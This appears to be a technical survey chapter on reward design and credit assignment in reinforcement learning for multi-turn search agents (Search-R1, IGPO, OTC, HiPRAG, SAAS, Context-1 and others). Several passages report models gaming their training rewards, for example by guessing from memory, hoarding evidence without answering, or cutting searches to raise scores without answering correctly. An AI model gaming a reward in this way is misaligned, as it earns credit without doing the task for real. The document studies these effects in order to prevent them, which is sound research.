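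Outcome rewards can raise accuracy while making a model rely less on search. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted a correct answer as supported if it appeared in the text the agent had retrieved. Search-R1 training made a 3-billion-parameter model more accurate on all seven tests. But the model also answered more often from memory, and the supported share of its correct answers fell from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle and from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue.

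They trace this to the arithmetic of GRPO. Take n attempts at one question, of which a share p found the answer in their search results. Let Δ be the accuracy of those attempts minus the accuracy of the others, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantages of the attempts that found the answer then add up to

n · p · (1 − p) · Δ / σ

Suppose three of five attempts find a passage containing the answer, but only one of those three answers correctly, while one of the other two guesses right. The attempt that found the passage and answered correctly gets +1.10, and the two that found it but answered wrong get −0.73 each, for a total of −0.37. Training therefore discourages searching on this question, because guessing worked slightly better.

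The remedy changes each token's advantage by at most 10%. When an attempt finds the answer but then answers incorrectly, the remedy penalizes the queries up to that point slightly less and the final answer slightly more. Later searches get slightly less credit, as do correct answers that did not use evidence available in the corpus. Average exact-match accuracy rose from 37.4% to 43.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 46.3% to 52.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, the share of correct answers that had supporting evidence rose from 76.9% to 93.4%.

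The correction is small but has a large effect. Liu and colleagues explain that it always pushes in the same direction, whereas the outcome credit for good searches largely cancels out between successful and failed attempts. When they removed the limit, training collapsed within 145 steps.

### Measuring the evidence

Liu and colleagues used a reward that requires only the answer. Huang and colleagues had training questions that came with a list of subquestions and the passages that answer them, so they could measure progress in more detail. They compared three signals.

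Evidence coverage is the share of subquestions whose passages the agent has retrieved so far. In the recorded attempt at the Burma question, the agent found two of the three facts, missing only the link between father and son, so its coverage was 0.67.

Coverage with prerequisites counts a fact only once the agent has also found the facts it depends on. Narathu's dynasty can't count until the agent has found that he is the father, so only the king's identity counts and the score is 0.33. If a later search finds the father link, coverage rises by 0.33, but coverage with prerequisites rises by 0.67 because the dynasty now counts too. The later search therefore gets credit for a passage that an earlier search found.

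Answer match is 1 once any retrieved document contains the answer and 0 until then. It needs no list of subquestions, but it is easy to satisfy by accident. If a question about Naratheinkha's father has the answer "Pagan", a passage that introduces Naratheinkha as a king of the Pagan dynasty earns full credit, although it contains no information about his father.

For all three signals, the reward for a search is how much it raises the highest score reached so far, so retrieving the same passage again earns no reward.

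StepSearch, an earlier method, scores the query itself. According to *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), its training data must include good intermediate queries, and the reward is the word-level F1 between those queries and the model's. If the recorded query is "Naratheinkha father", the query "parents of Naratheinkha" shares one word with it and scores 0.4, though it might find the same passage. Scoring the search results instead avoids penalising different wording.

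### Breaking ties

The simplest way to use coverage is to add it to the score for the answer. Huang and colleagues multiply it by 0.25 first, so that a fully correct answer always beats a completely wrong one. Suppose five attempts at the Burma question all fail after finding different amounts of evidence:

| Attempts | Coverage | Reward with bonus | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
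|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 0.167 | 0 | +1.43 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0.083 | 0 | +0.24 |
| D and E | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.96 |

The model can now learn from the group. As with the format reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.05 would give practically the same advantages as 0.25. Lowering the weight to keep retrieval rewards from dominating therefore won't weaken their effect in groups where every attempt fails.

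The weight matters when the answers differ in quality, because a large bonus can rank a worse answer above a better one. Huang and colleagues checked this on pairs of saved attempts whose answers had different scores. With a weight of 0.25, coverage with prerequisites reversed the order of 0.57% of the pairs, and answer match reversed 1.49%. With a weight of 1, they reversed 1.99% and 3.90%.

A bonus can break a tie between attempts only if they found different amounts of evidence. Coverage with prerequisites and answer match each separated the attempts in only 35 of the 183 groups in which every answer scored zero. In the other groups, the attempts had made equal progress, often none.

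### Credit for the attempt or for the query

Adding a bonus to the reward still gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Huang and colleagues also tried a more local method. They leave the outcome advantage unchanged, compare how much each attempt's search added at a given step, and give the resulting credit only to the tokens in that search's query.

Suppose the five attempts above made one search each, and B and C then guessed "Pagan" correctly from the passage on Naratheinkha. Attempt A, which had found the most evidence, answered "Toungoo". Local credit has a weight of 0.5, multiplied by the length of the whole tool call divided by the length of the query. If the query makes up half the call, these factors cancel and the advantages are as follows:

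| Attempts | Outcome only | Bonus on the whole attempt | Local credit, query words | Local credit, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: most evidence, wrong answer | −0.73 | −0.53 | +0.70 | −0.73 |
| B and C: some evidence, right answer | +1.10 | +1.09 | +1.33 | +1.10 |
| D and E: no evidence, wrong answer | −0.73 | −0.82 | −1.69 | −0.73 |

The bonus softens the penalty on A's query but still discourages it. Local credit encourages the query and leaves the blame on the answer.

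Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each signal and each method, on the same 14,000 questions, and measured the average F1 of its answers over 3,197 test questions. Training on the outcome alone gave an average F1 of 51.25.

| Signal | Bonus on the whole attempt | Credit on the query |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |
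| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

The three whole-attempt scores are too close to rank. With every signal, crediting the query did better than crediting the whole attempt, but only barely when coverage required prerequisites. The prerequisite rule probably does more harm when credit goes to individual queries, because it can reward the wrong query. A bonus on the whole attempt depends only on the total, so its timing doesn't matter.

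Local coverage credit raised F1 by 4.8 points on multi-hop questions and by 1.2 on single-fact questions. To check that the gain came from matching credit to the right query, Huang and colleagues shuffled the credits among attempts at the same question. The score fell to 52.22 with coverage credit and to 50.39 with answer-match credit, the latter lower than with training on the outcome alone.

Local coverage credit gave 52.07 when applied only to groups with tied answer scores and 54.02 when applied only to the other groups. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from correcting misplaced blame, as in attempt A, and less from breaking ties. The comparison is confounded, though, because each restriction also reduced the total amount of credit.

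On a separate set of 1,200 questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, while searches per question rose only from 2.45 to 2.55. At a given level of coverage, however, the model's answers were no better than before. Liu and colleagues also found that rewarding searches helped a model find evidence but did little to improve how it read that evidence. Their 3-billion-parameter model retrieved the answer on 64.7% of questions, up from 45.8%, but once it had done so, it answered correctly about 66% of the time under either method.

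### Why an earlier experiment found little gain

In their follow-up to Search-R1, published in May 2025, Jin and colleagues had concluded that retrieval rewards were unnecessary. They added 0.1 to the reward when an answer was wrong but properly formatted and the correct answer appeared in the search results. Exact-match accuracy over seven tests changed as follows:

| Model and method | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
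|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 42.0% | 41.0% |

Larger bonuses lowered accuracy further. Jin and colleagues reasoned that the outcome reward already encourages good queries, since a model rarely answers correctly without them.

The signal does not explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues also tried answer match as a bonus on the whole attempt, which is nearly the same reward as Jin and colleagues used, and gained 1.4 points of F1 and 2.1 of exact match. However, only wrong answers could receive Jin and colleagues' bonus, so it narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers without favouring a well-researched correct answer over a guess. Their 7-billion-parameter model already received 0.4 for a wrong answer in the right format, and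 the bonus raised this to half the reward for a correct one.

The training questions probably matter more. Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. When one search is enough, a model usually answers correctly if it finds the answer and incorrectly if it doesn't, so a retrieval reward adds little information. More than half of Huang and colleagues' questions had three or four hops, and an attempt can complete some of the hops and still fail.

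A retrieval reward also adds less under PPO, because PPO's critic can already credit promising early queries and PPO has no groups whose scores can tie. Two of the three losses in the table came with PPO, and the changes under GRPO were a point or less.

Finally, Jin and colleagues never tried putting credit on the query. Doing so accounts for more than half of the 3.1 points that Huang and colleagues gained with coverage. The two results are compatible if a small bonus on the whole attempt helps little and credit on the right query helps more.

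### Using the model's own confidence

Lists of subquestions exist only for questions built to include them. An alternative needs just the correct answer and measures how much each search raises the model's confidence in it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, give search t the reward

r_t = log π(answer | everything up to search t) − log π(answer | everything up to search t − 1)

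where log π is averaged over the answer's tokens. The training program inserts the correct answer after each search and reads off the probability the model assigns to it. It does this for all the searches in one pass, so the cost is small.

Suppose the model gives "Pagan" a probability of 0.2 before searching, 0.6 after a passage that calls Naratheinkha a Pagan king, and 0.9 after a passage on his father. The rewards for the two searches are 1.10 and 0.41. IGPO rescales these rewards within the group, then gives each query its own reward plus those of the later searches and the final answer, optionally discounting the later ones. Even when every attempt in a group fails, the rewards usually differ. The example also shows a weakness, since the larger reward went to the passage that made the answer easier to guess.

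A search may also turn out to be useful only later. If the first passage gives Naratheinkha's name and reign but not his dynasty, the model's confidence in "Pagan" may not change. IGPO then credits that query only through the searches that follow it, and a useless first query would get the same credit.

*LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) scores each search after the attempt is complete. It replaces one search and its results with a placeholder, leaves the rest in place, and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Suppose that probability is 0.9 with the full record and 0.5 without the opening search, because the remaining passage does not connect Narathu to the dates in the question. The opening search then gets a reward of log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If two searches both return the decisive passage, however, removing either one changes the probability little, so neither gets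 much credit.

Zhu and colleagues compare each score with the group's average, which can turn a harmful search into a seemingly good one if the others were worse. They therefore discard any credit whose sign changes in this step. With a 3-billion model, average exact match over seven tests came out at:

| | Without the sign check | With the sign check |
|---|---|---|
| IGPO | 27.3% | 28.2% |
| LOTAPO | 28.5% | 32.6% |

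Looking back from the end of the attempt adds little by itself, and most of LOTAPO's lead comes from combining it with the check. Plain outcome training reached 26.3% and StepSearch at most 23.5%. But Jin and colleagues reported 33.6% for the same starting model with GRPO and an outcome reward, using a similar corpus and retriever and 500 training steps instead of 200. LOTAPO may mostly make learning faster, and a comparison at 500 steps would show whether its advantage lasts.

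Bonuses like these can change which behaviour scores best. An agent rewarded for coverage can collect evidence, never answer properly, and still receive some reward. Potential-based shaping, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, avoids this. It assigns each stage of an attempt a value, called its potential, and rewards the agent by the change in potential from one stage to the next. These rewards add up to the last potential minus the first. If all attempts at a question have the same first potential and the same last potential, they receive the same total, so the bonus affects when the agent receives credit but not which policy is best. *TIPS* applies this to search, using the probability that a teacher model gives the correct answer as the potential. It reports a relative improvement of 11.8% over PPO in exact-match score for a 7-billion-parameter model.

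In *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) leave the reward for completed answers unchanged. Their method runs several partial searches and is more likely to continue those that have raised the model's probability of the correct answer. They had noticed that this probability rises much more in successful attempts than in failed ones. On average, the method beat the strongest alternative by 2.9% with a 3-billion-parameter model and by 1.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

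### Asking another model

A separate language model can judge searches directly. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) use a judge with 120 billion parameters in a method called CW-GRPO. The judge checks whether each search returned new, relevant evidence and whether the reasoning of the model being trained was sound. In a successful attempt, only the searches that pass both checks share the credit, while the average credit per search stays the same.

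Suppose a successful attempt at the Burma question has an advantage of +1.10 and includes three searches, of which the first, "Burma history", is useless. That search now gets 0, the two useful ones get +1.65 each, and the final answer keeps +1.10.

Every decision in a failed attempt still gets equal credit. A sensible query may find nothing because the corpus lacks the passage, and the judge can't reliably tell which decision caused the failure. This is cautious, but it gives up local credit where it works best, on good queries in failed attempts.

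The judge agreed with human annotators 95% of the time on a sample of 97 searches. With the judge, accuracy on 400 hard questions rose from 29.9% under ordinary GRPO to 31.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 21.0% to 22.3% for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, gains of about five or six questions. When the judge checked only the evidence or only the reasoning, the larger model scored 28.6% and 29.2% respectively, worse than with no judge, evidently because partial judgements can reward the wrong searches.

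*R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores evidence by how well another model answers the question with it. Before answering, the policy writes out the relevant facts it has found. A frozen model from a different family then answers the question given these facts, and the F1 of its answer becomes part of the reward. Because the models differ, the policy can't earn this reward through quirks that the frozen model doesn't share. Poor evidence can still score well if the frozen model can answer correctly without it.

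A method called s3 addresses that problem by subtracting a baseline. It trains only the search agent and leaves the answering to a frozen model. The reward is the frozen model's accuracy with the documents the agent found, minus its accuracy with the results of a single search. If the frozen model can already answer from memory or from one search, the agent gets no reward for searching further, so training is directed towards questions where extra searching helps. On the Burma question, though, the frozen model may guess "Pagan" after a single search, and then even a complete and careful search earns zero. Chroma cites s3 as evidence that a reward for search quality can produce strong agents from little training data.

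### A controlled comparison

Most of these methods beat an outcome-only baseline in the experiments of the people who proposed them, but each project used its own questions and settings. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, rebuilt four methods in the same code and trained them on the same 9,000 multi-hop questions. Besides outcome-only training and IGPO, they included GiGPO, which finds similar moments in different attempts and compares what the model did next, and Tree-GRPO, which branches attempts partway through so that several continuations share a beginning. Average exact match over five tests was:

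| Starting model and tool-call format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native format | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native format | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 tags | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 tags | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 tags | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |

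Outcome-only training performed best in three of five settings. IGPO nearly matched it on the strongest model but failed badly on the base model, which had not learned to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues think that such a model's confidence in the answer is a weak indicator of search quality. After training, the base model searched exactly once per question.

They also found that the 2018 Wikipedia corpus many of these projects share lacks 295,331 passages that multi-hop questions depend on, so 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions had missing evidence. The outcome-only model answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory in most cases, and for 866 of them some attempts succeeded and others failed. Training on those 866 questions rewards lucky guesses. Adding the missing passages raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the four methods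 in that test, and moved outcome-only training from third place to first.

Incomplete evidence may also help explain why Jin et al. and Huang et al. disagree. Jin et al. used the 2018 corpus and included HotpotQA, one of the affected question sets. Huang et al. kept only questions whose evidence was in their corpus, so a good search could always be rewarded. Retrieval rewards depend even more than outcome rewards on a complete corpus and accurate labels.

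Zhao and colleagues do not include credit based on annotated evidence in their comparison, though it has the clearest support so far, from Huang and colleagues. That result comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and questions written for the purpose, so it needs repeating with larger models.

### Context-1's reward

Because Chroma's Context-1 returns documents, its reward consists almost entirely of retrieval terms. The main one is an F-score for the final list of documents. It combines precision P, the share of returned documents that are relevant, with recall R, the share of relevant documents that the agent returned:

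F = (1 + w) · P · R / (w · P + R)

With w = 1, this is the ordinary F1. Chroma starts with w = 16 and lowers it to 4 during training. The starting value weights recall sixteen times as heavily as precision, because the model that writes the answer can ignore irrelevant documents but has no access to those the search missed.

Suppose the Burma question needs three passages. One attempt returns ten documents that include all three, and another returns two documents, both relevant. Early in training, w = 16, so the long list scores 0.88 and the short one 0.68, which favours broad searching. Later, w = 4 and the scores are 0.68 and 0.71, which favours the shorter list, because the model can by then search well enough to be selective.

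Each of the other terms prevents a particular kind of bad behaviour:

| Term | What it does | Behaviour it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory recall | Gives credit for relevant documents seen at any point, even if the agent later discarded them | Sending one or two broad queries and returning whatever comes back |
| Answer bonus | Adds 1.0 if a returned passage contains the answer itself | Returning documents on the right topic that lack the answer |
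| Pruning penalty | Subtracts 0.1 for each discarding call after three in a row, up to 0.5 | Discarding passages one at a time over many turns |
| Turn penalty | Rises from 0 at 64 turns to 0.5 at 128 | Continuing to search when little new turns up |
| Floor | Sets a minimum reward for attempts that finish without an error, but never raises a reward above its value before penalties | Penalties pushing a completed attempt below one that crashed |

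Trajectory recall is especially useful early in training, when the model often discards the wrong passages. Without it, a good search would look like a bad one if the model then discarded the relevant passages it found. The harness records everything the model saw, so the reward can distinguish bad searches from bad decisions about what to discard.

Context-1 found 73.9% of the needed documents during its searches, up from 64.0% for the model it started from, and returned 64.1%, up from 36.1%. It found a passage with the answer on 79.8% of tasks, up from 54.1%. These gains come from imitation training and all the reward terms together. The share of needed documents returned rose far more than the share found, so a large part of what Context-1 learned was to keep the right documents after finding them.

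## Teaching the model when to stop searching

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model gets the same reward for a correct answer after three searches as after one. An extra search sometimes corrects a wrong answer and is never penalized, so the model has a reason to keep searching. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) trained an agent this way. By training step 50, the agent searched in almost every attempt. Later in the run, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

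### Over-searching and under-searching

An agent over-searches when it looks up something it already knows or has already found. It under-searches when it answers from memory, or after one broad query, without the evidence it needs. On the Burma question, an agent over-searches if it reads that Naratheinkha's father was Narathu, a Pagan king, and then searches for Narathu's dynasty. It under-searches if it guesses "Pagan" after one passage on Naratheinkha. The answer is correct in both cases, so accuracy alone does not reveal either fault.

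Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, measured both by splitting attempts into steps. For each search, they asked the model to answer its own query without the results, using only its memory and the text so far. For each step without a search, they checked whether what the model wrote was correct. This gives two rates:

over-search rate = searches the model could have done without / all searches

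under-search rate = wrong steps without a search / all steps without a search

On four multi-hop tests, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model did not need 27.7% of its searches, and 34.0% of the steps it took without searching were wrong. For R1-Searcher, the rates were 20.2% and 63%. The second rate counts only wrong steps, so it misses cases where the model should have searched but guessed correctly.

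### When a penalty teaches guessing

The obvious remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty c for each search. If p_n is the chance of answering correctly after n searches, and a correct answer earns 1, the expected score is

p_n − c · n

Suppose a model that guesses the answer to the Burma question is right 40% of the time. One search finds Naratheinkha's name and raises this to 50%. A second search finds his father and the dynasty, which raises it to 90%, and a third search to check the answer raises it to 92%. The expected scores are:

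| Searches | Chance of a correct answer | Score, c = 0.01 | Score, c = 0.10 | Score, c = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The third search adds two points of accuracy, so it is worthwhile only while the penalty per search, c, is below 0.02. Two searches beat a guess only while 0.90 − 2c is more than 0.40, so above a penalty of 0.25 the best policy is to guess, and accuracy drops from 90% to 40%. The first search adds only 0.10 by itself, but it makes the second one possible. A policy based only on the gain from the next search would therefore stop searching once the penalty exceeded 0.10, well below 0.25.

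With a penalty of 0.30 per search, GRPO would push the model towards guessing quickly. Suppose that in three of five attempts the model searches twice and answers correctly, and in the other two it guesses without searching and gets one right. The scores are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1 and 0. The correct guess gets an advantage of +1.57, and each correct answer that used searches gets −0.11. Once every attempt is a guess, training has no searches left to reinforce.

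The right penalty also varies by question. If the model's guess were right 80% of the time, two searches would no longer raise its expected reward once the penalty reached 0.05. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty, accuracy fell below that of outcome-only training, the number of searches dropped sharply, and training collapsed around step 250.

### Shrinking the reward with each search

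In *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the number of tool calls grows. They call the method OTC, for optimal tool call-controlled policy optimisation. A wrong answer earns zero, however few searches the model made. When they instead added a reward for fewer searches to the reward for correctness, the model raised its score by searching less without answering correctly.

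With PPO, the factor for m calls is

cos(πm / (2m + k))

where k is the maximum number of calls, 4 in their search experiments. The factor is 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.59 with three. In the Burma example, the expected scores are 0.40, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.54, so two searches still win. But if the guess were right more than 64% of the time, it would score higher than two searches that lead to the right answer 90% of the time. Multiplying protects against useless guesses but still rewards fairly good ones.

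With GRPO, Wang and colleagues estimate how many calls a question needs from the fewest calls, n, in any correct attempt at it so far. If n is at least 1, their formula simplifies to

sin(πm / (m + n))

The factor is 1 when m equals n. If n is 2, the factor is 0.95 for three calls and 0.87 for four. If n is 0, the cosine formula applies instead.

They compared OTC with Search-R1 training on models that had not learned to follow instructions. Each cell shows the Search-R1 result followed by the OTC result, with accuracy measured by exact match:

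| Model and method | Natural Questions, searches | Natural Questions, accuracy | HotpotQA, searches | HotpotQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.72 → 1.03 | 27.9% → 26.0% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.80 → 1.39 | 31.2% → 36.5% |
| 7 billion, PPO | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.74 → 1.46 | 38.0% → 38.3% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 1.70 → 0.99 | 39.9% → 44.4% | 2.11 → 1.01 | 34.1% → 36.6% |

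The larger PPO model cut its searches by 61% to 68% with almost no loss in accuracy. It also searched more on multi-hop tests than on single-fact ones. The smaller PPO model averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches on all seven tests, so it had learned to search once regardless of the question. The accuracy gains with GRPO may partly reflect more stable training, since OTC delayed the collapse GRPO is prone to. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary.

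A single lucky guess can distort the estimate n. If the model guesses "Pagan" without searching, n drops to 0, and from then on a careful two-search answer earns only 0.71. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) reran OTC on a 27-billion-parameter model, which averaged 0.01 tool calls per attempt after step 300.

Ye and colleagues instead fix a budget for each task before training. A judge model takes a successful recorded search and reduces it to the steps that were essential, and the number of steps becomes the budget. The cost of an attempt is

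u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + share of the needed evidence not found

and the reward for a correct answer is 1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ(1 − u)), where γ sets how steeply calls are priced. If the Burma question has a budget of two, two searches that find all the evidence cost 1 and earn a reward of 1. A correct guess also costs 1, because it found none of the evidence, so guessing gains nothing over a full search. Each group also includes the recorded search as an extra attempt, so that at least one attempt always uses the tools.

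On GAIA, the 9-billion-parameter model answered 40.2% of questions correctly before training, with 8.26 calls per question. After training, it scored 39.8% with 3.42 calls when a tag in the prompt asked for low effort, and 43.8% with 4.44 calls when the tag asked for high effort. The rerun of OTC scored 40.6% with 5.01 calls. These calls include page reading and code as well as searches. But on four multi-hop tests, the trained model lost accuracy at both settings. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with the low tag and 70.4% with the high tag. Most of these questions need two facts, which leaves few calls to cut.

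### Judging each search

A count of searches cannot show which ones were unnecessary. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, have the model write its reasoning in separate steps and judge each one during training. For a search step, they put the query to the model as a question on its own. If a second model finds that the answer matches what the search step concluded, they count the search as unnecessary. For a step without a search, another model checks the facts and logic, and an error counts as under-searching. The reward is

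R = 0.8 · A + 0.2 · F + 0.4 · A · F · (good steps / all steps)

where A is 1 for a correct answer and F is 1 for the right format. A correct attempt with two good steps out of three earns 1.27, one with only good steps earns 1.4, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2. Like Verma's gate, the bonus pays nothing for a wrong answer.

The 3-billion-parameter model made 1.75 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1. Wu and colleagues also tried rewarding only one kind of good step. Accuracy here accepts any answer that contains the reference:

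| Bonus rewards | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Avoiding unnecessary searches | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Avoiding errors made without searching | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Discouraging only unnecessary searches made the model too hesitant to search, and accuracy fell slightly. Most of the gain in accuracy came from discouraging the model from searching too little.

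HiPRAG's main result is that the over-search rate fell from over 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from the earlier study, which measured the rate differently. With the same detector and output format, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the bonus had an over-search rate of 5.2% and an accuracy of 61.2%, compared with an accuracy of 67.2% with the bonus. The detector also doesn't account for what the agent has already read. If a passage has just named Narathu's dynasty, a second search for the dynasty counts as necessary unless the model knows the answer from memory.

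It is unclear whether HiPRAG saves searches. When Tang and colleagues retrained HiPRAG and Search-R1 with a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPRAG was more accurate (49.8% against 42.9%) but made more searches per question (2.19 against 1.25). It also searched on every question that the model could answer from memory.

### What the model knows

A good stopping rule depends on the chance that the model would be right if it answered now. The model has to estimate this chance, but the survey by Tang and colleagues describes language models as poor judges of the limits of their own knowledge. A developer can't determine the chance from a single attempt either, because a model that answers correctly without searching may have known the answer or guessed it. The limits of the model's knowledge also change during training. In the SAAS experiments, the share of questions the model could answer without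 searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

*Search Wisely*, by Wu and colleagues, measures the model's confidence as the probability of the least likely token in an attempt's search queries. If the model searches, a correct answer earns 1 when this probability is above 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Starting from a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, this reward raised average exact match from 30.9% with ordinary GRPO to 34.4%. The under-search rate fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, but the over-search rate fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%. The model can be confident in a query it doesn't need, and the confidence test doesn't apply to attempts without a search, so a lucky guess made without searching still earns full reward. Training from scratch with this reward failed because the model did not learn to search effectively.

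Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, measure confidence in the conclusion of each step instead. Before training, they had the model write 32 conclusions in each of 50,000 situations and recorded how often it was right at each level of uncertainty. This gives a curve that converts uncertainty into an estimated chance of being right, called reliability. During training, the scores are

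no search: reliability now − a fixed reference level

search: reliability with the results − reliability without them

Suppose the reference level is 0.5 and the model's reliability on Naratheinkha's father is 0.3. Answering from memory scores −0.2, even if the model happens to name Narathu. A search that raises reliability to 0.8 scores +0.5. The average score over all steps is added to the reward for the answer and format.

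Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.3% over seven tests, compared with 67.2% for HiPRAG on the same lenient measure of accuracy. It made 20.9% fewer searches than HiPRAG on single-fact questions and 6.6% more on multi-hop ones, which came to 6.8% fewer overall. A good stopping rule should produce this pattern, though the overall reduction is small. The method does not detect errors the model makes confidently, and the curve stays fixed while the model changes.

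SAAS tests the model's knowledge directly throughout training. The model attempts each question several times and may search in some attempts but not others. If at least two attempts without search succeed, Tang and colleagues treat search as unnecessary and penalise every search. If only attempts with search succeed, they penalise only the searches beyond the fewest used in a correct attempt. In unclear cases they apply no penalty. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and it begins only after accuracy has stopped improving under an outcome reward.

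With a 3-billion-parameter model, SAAS reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 for Search-R1. With 7 billion parameters, it reached 48.7% with 0.97 searches, about a point below HiPRAG but with fewer than half as many searches. Applying the penalty from the start lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 40.9%. SAAS can still misclassify questions that are easy to guess. If the model guessed "Pagan" correctly twice by luck, SAAS would mark the Burma question as one that needs no search.

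### Checking whether the results are enough

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Searcher*, concentrate on under-searching. They define two boundaries for each query. The retrieval boundary holds if the results contain every fact needed to answer the query, and the reasoning boundary holds if the model also picks out those facts and uses them. After each search, the model extracts facts for the main words in its query and labels the results:

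| Label | Facts found | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | All | Answer |
| Insufficient | Some | Search for the missing facts |
| Mismatched | None | Add a constraint to the query and search again |

If the model searches for the father of Burma's 1171-1174 monarch and finds only a passage on Naratheinkha, the results are insufficient, and it should next search for Naratheinkha's father.

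Zhang and colleagues first taught the model this routine with 1,617 examples written with the help of a larger model, then used reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The reward for a wrong answer drops by 0.1 if the answer is missing from the extracted facts and by another 0.1 if the model searched only once. Invalid formatting lowers the reward by 0.1 in either case. All else equal, a model that fails after one search therefore gets a lower reward than one that fails after searching again.

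The 3-billion-parameter model reached 38.1% exact match over seven tests, compared with 35.2% for AutoRefine, a similar method that condenses results after each search. It also searched more, 2.05 times per question compared with 1.61. Without the penalty for searching only once, accuracy fell to 33.2%. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 42.8% to AutoRefine's 40.2% with about the same number of searches, 2.03 and 2.06, so the gain does not come only from searching more.

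### A learned rule or a plain cap

A cap on the number of searches is easier to build than a learned stopping rule, and it avoids the risk that the model learns during training to guess instead of searching. It also stops an agent that is stuck. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the 9-billion-parameter model hit a cap of 20 calls in 15.6% of its GAIA attempts before training, and almost all of those attempts ended in wrong answers. Training cut the share that hit the cap to 1.4% at the low-effort setting. The calls saved in these attempts made up 58.5% of the total reduction in calls, and a lower cap could have achieved some of that without training.

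But a cap sets the same limit for easy and hard questions. A cap of two searches would suit the Burma question above, where two searches give a 90% chance of success. It would leave a four-hop question unfinished and still allow a wasted search on a question the model can answer from memory. When Zhang and colleagues raised R2-Searcher's limit on search rounds, its accuracy improved, with smaller gains beyond five rounds, although two were enough for many questions.

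Stating the budget in the prompt did not help either. When Ye and colleagues tried this with the untrained 9-billion-parameter model, its success rate on GAIA fell from 40.2% to 35.4%, and its average number of calls rose slightly, from 8.26 to 8.50. Their trained agent still made more calls on questions where the original model had needed more, so it had not simply learned a lower limit. A fairer test of the learned rule would compare it with a hard cap that gives the same average number of calls. Until that comparison is done, it is safest to train the model to stop and keep a generous cap for when it doesn't.

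## Searches that outgrow the context window

The Burma question takes two or three searches. Search-R1 adds at most 500 tokens of passages after each one, so a whole attempt stays short. BrowseComp-style questions can take dozens of searches, and an agent that opens web pages reads much more at every step. According to *REDSearcher* (2026), attempts at such questions often reach up to 128,000 tokens.

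The context window is the largest amount of text a model can process at once. If the history fills it, the attempt ends without an answer unless the harness makes room. A bigger window postpones the problem, but the model then has more text to process before each new action. Old and irrelevant passages also lower the quality of its work, an effect Chroma calls context rot.

Long searches also vary widely in duration. *Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, during training, the longest attempts made dozens more tool calls than the shortest and wrote up to a hundred times as many tokens. A training program that needs the whole batch has to wait for the slowest attempt.

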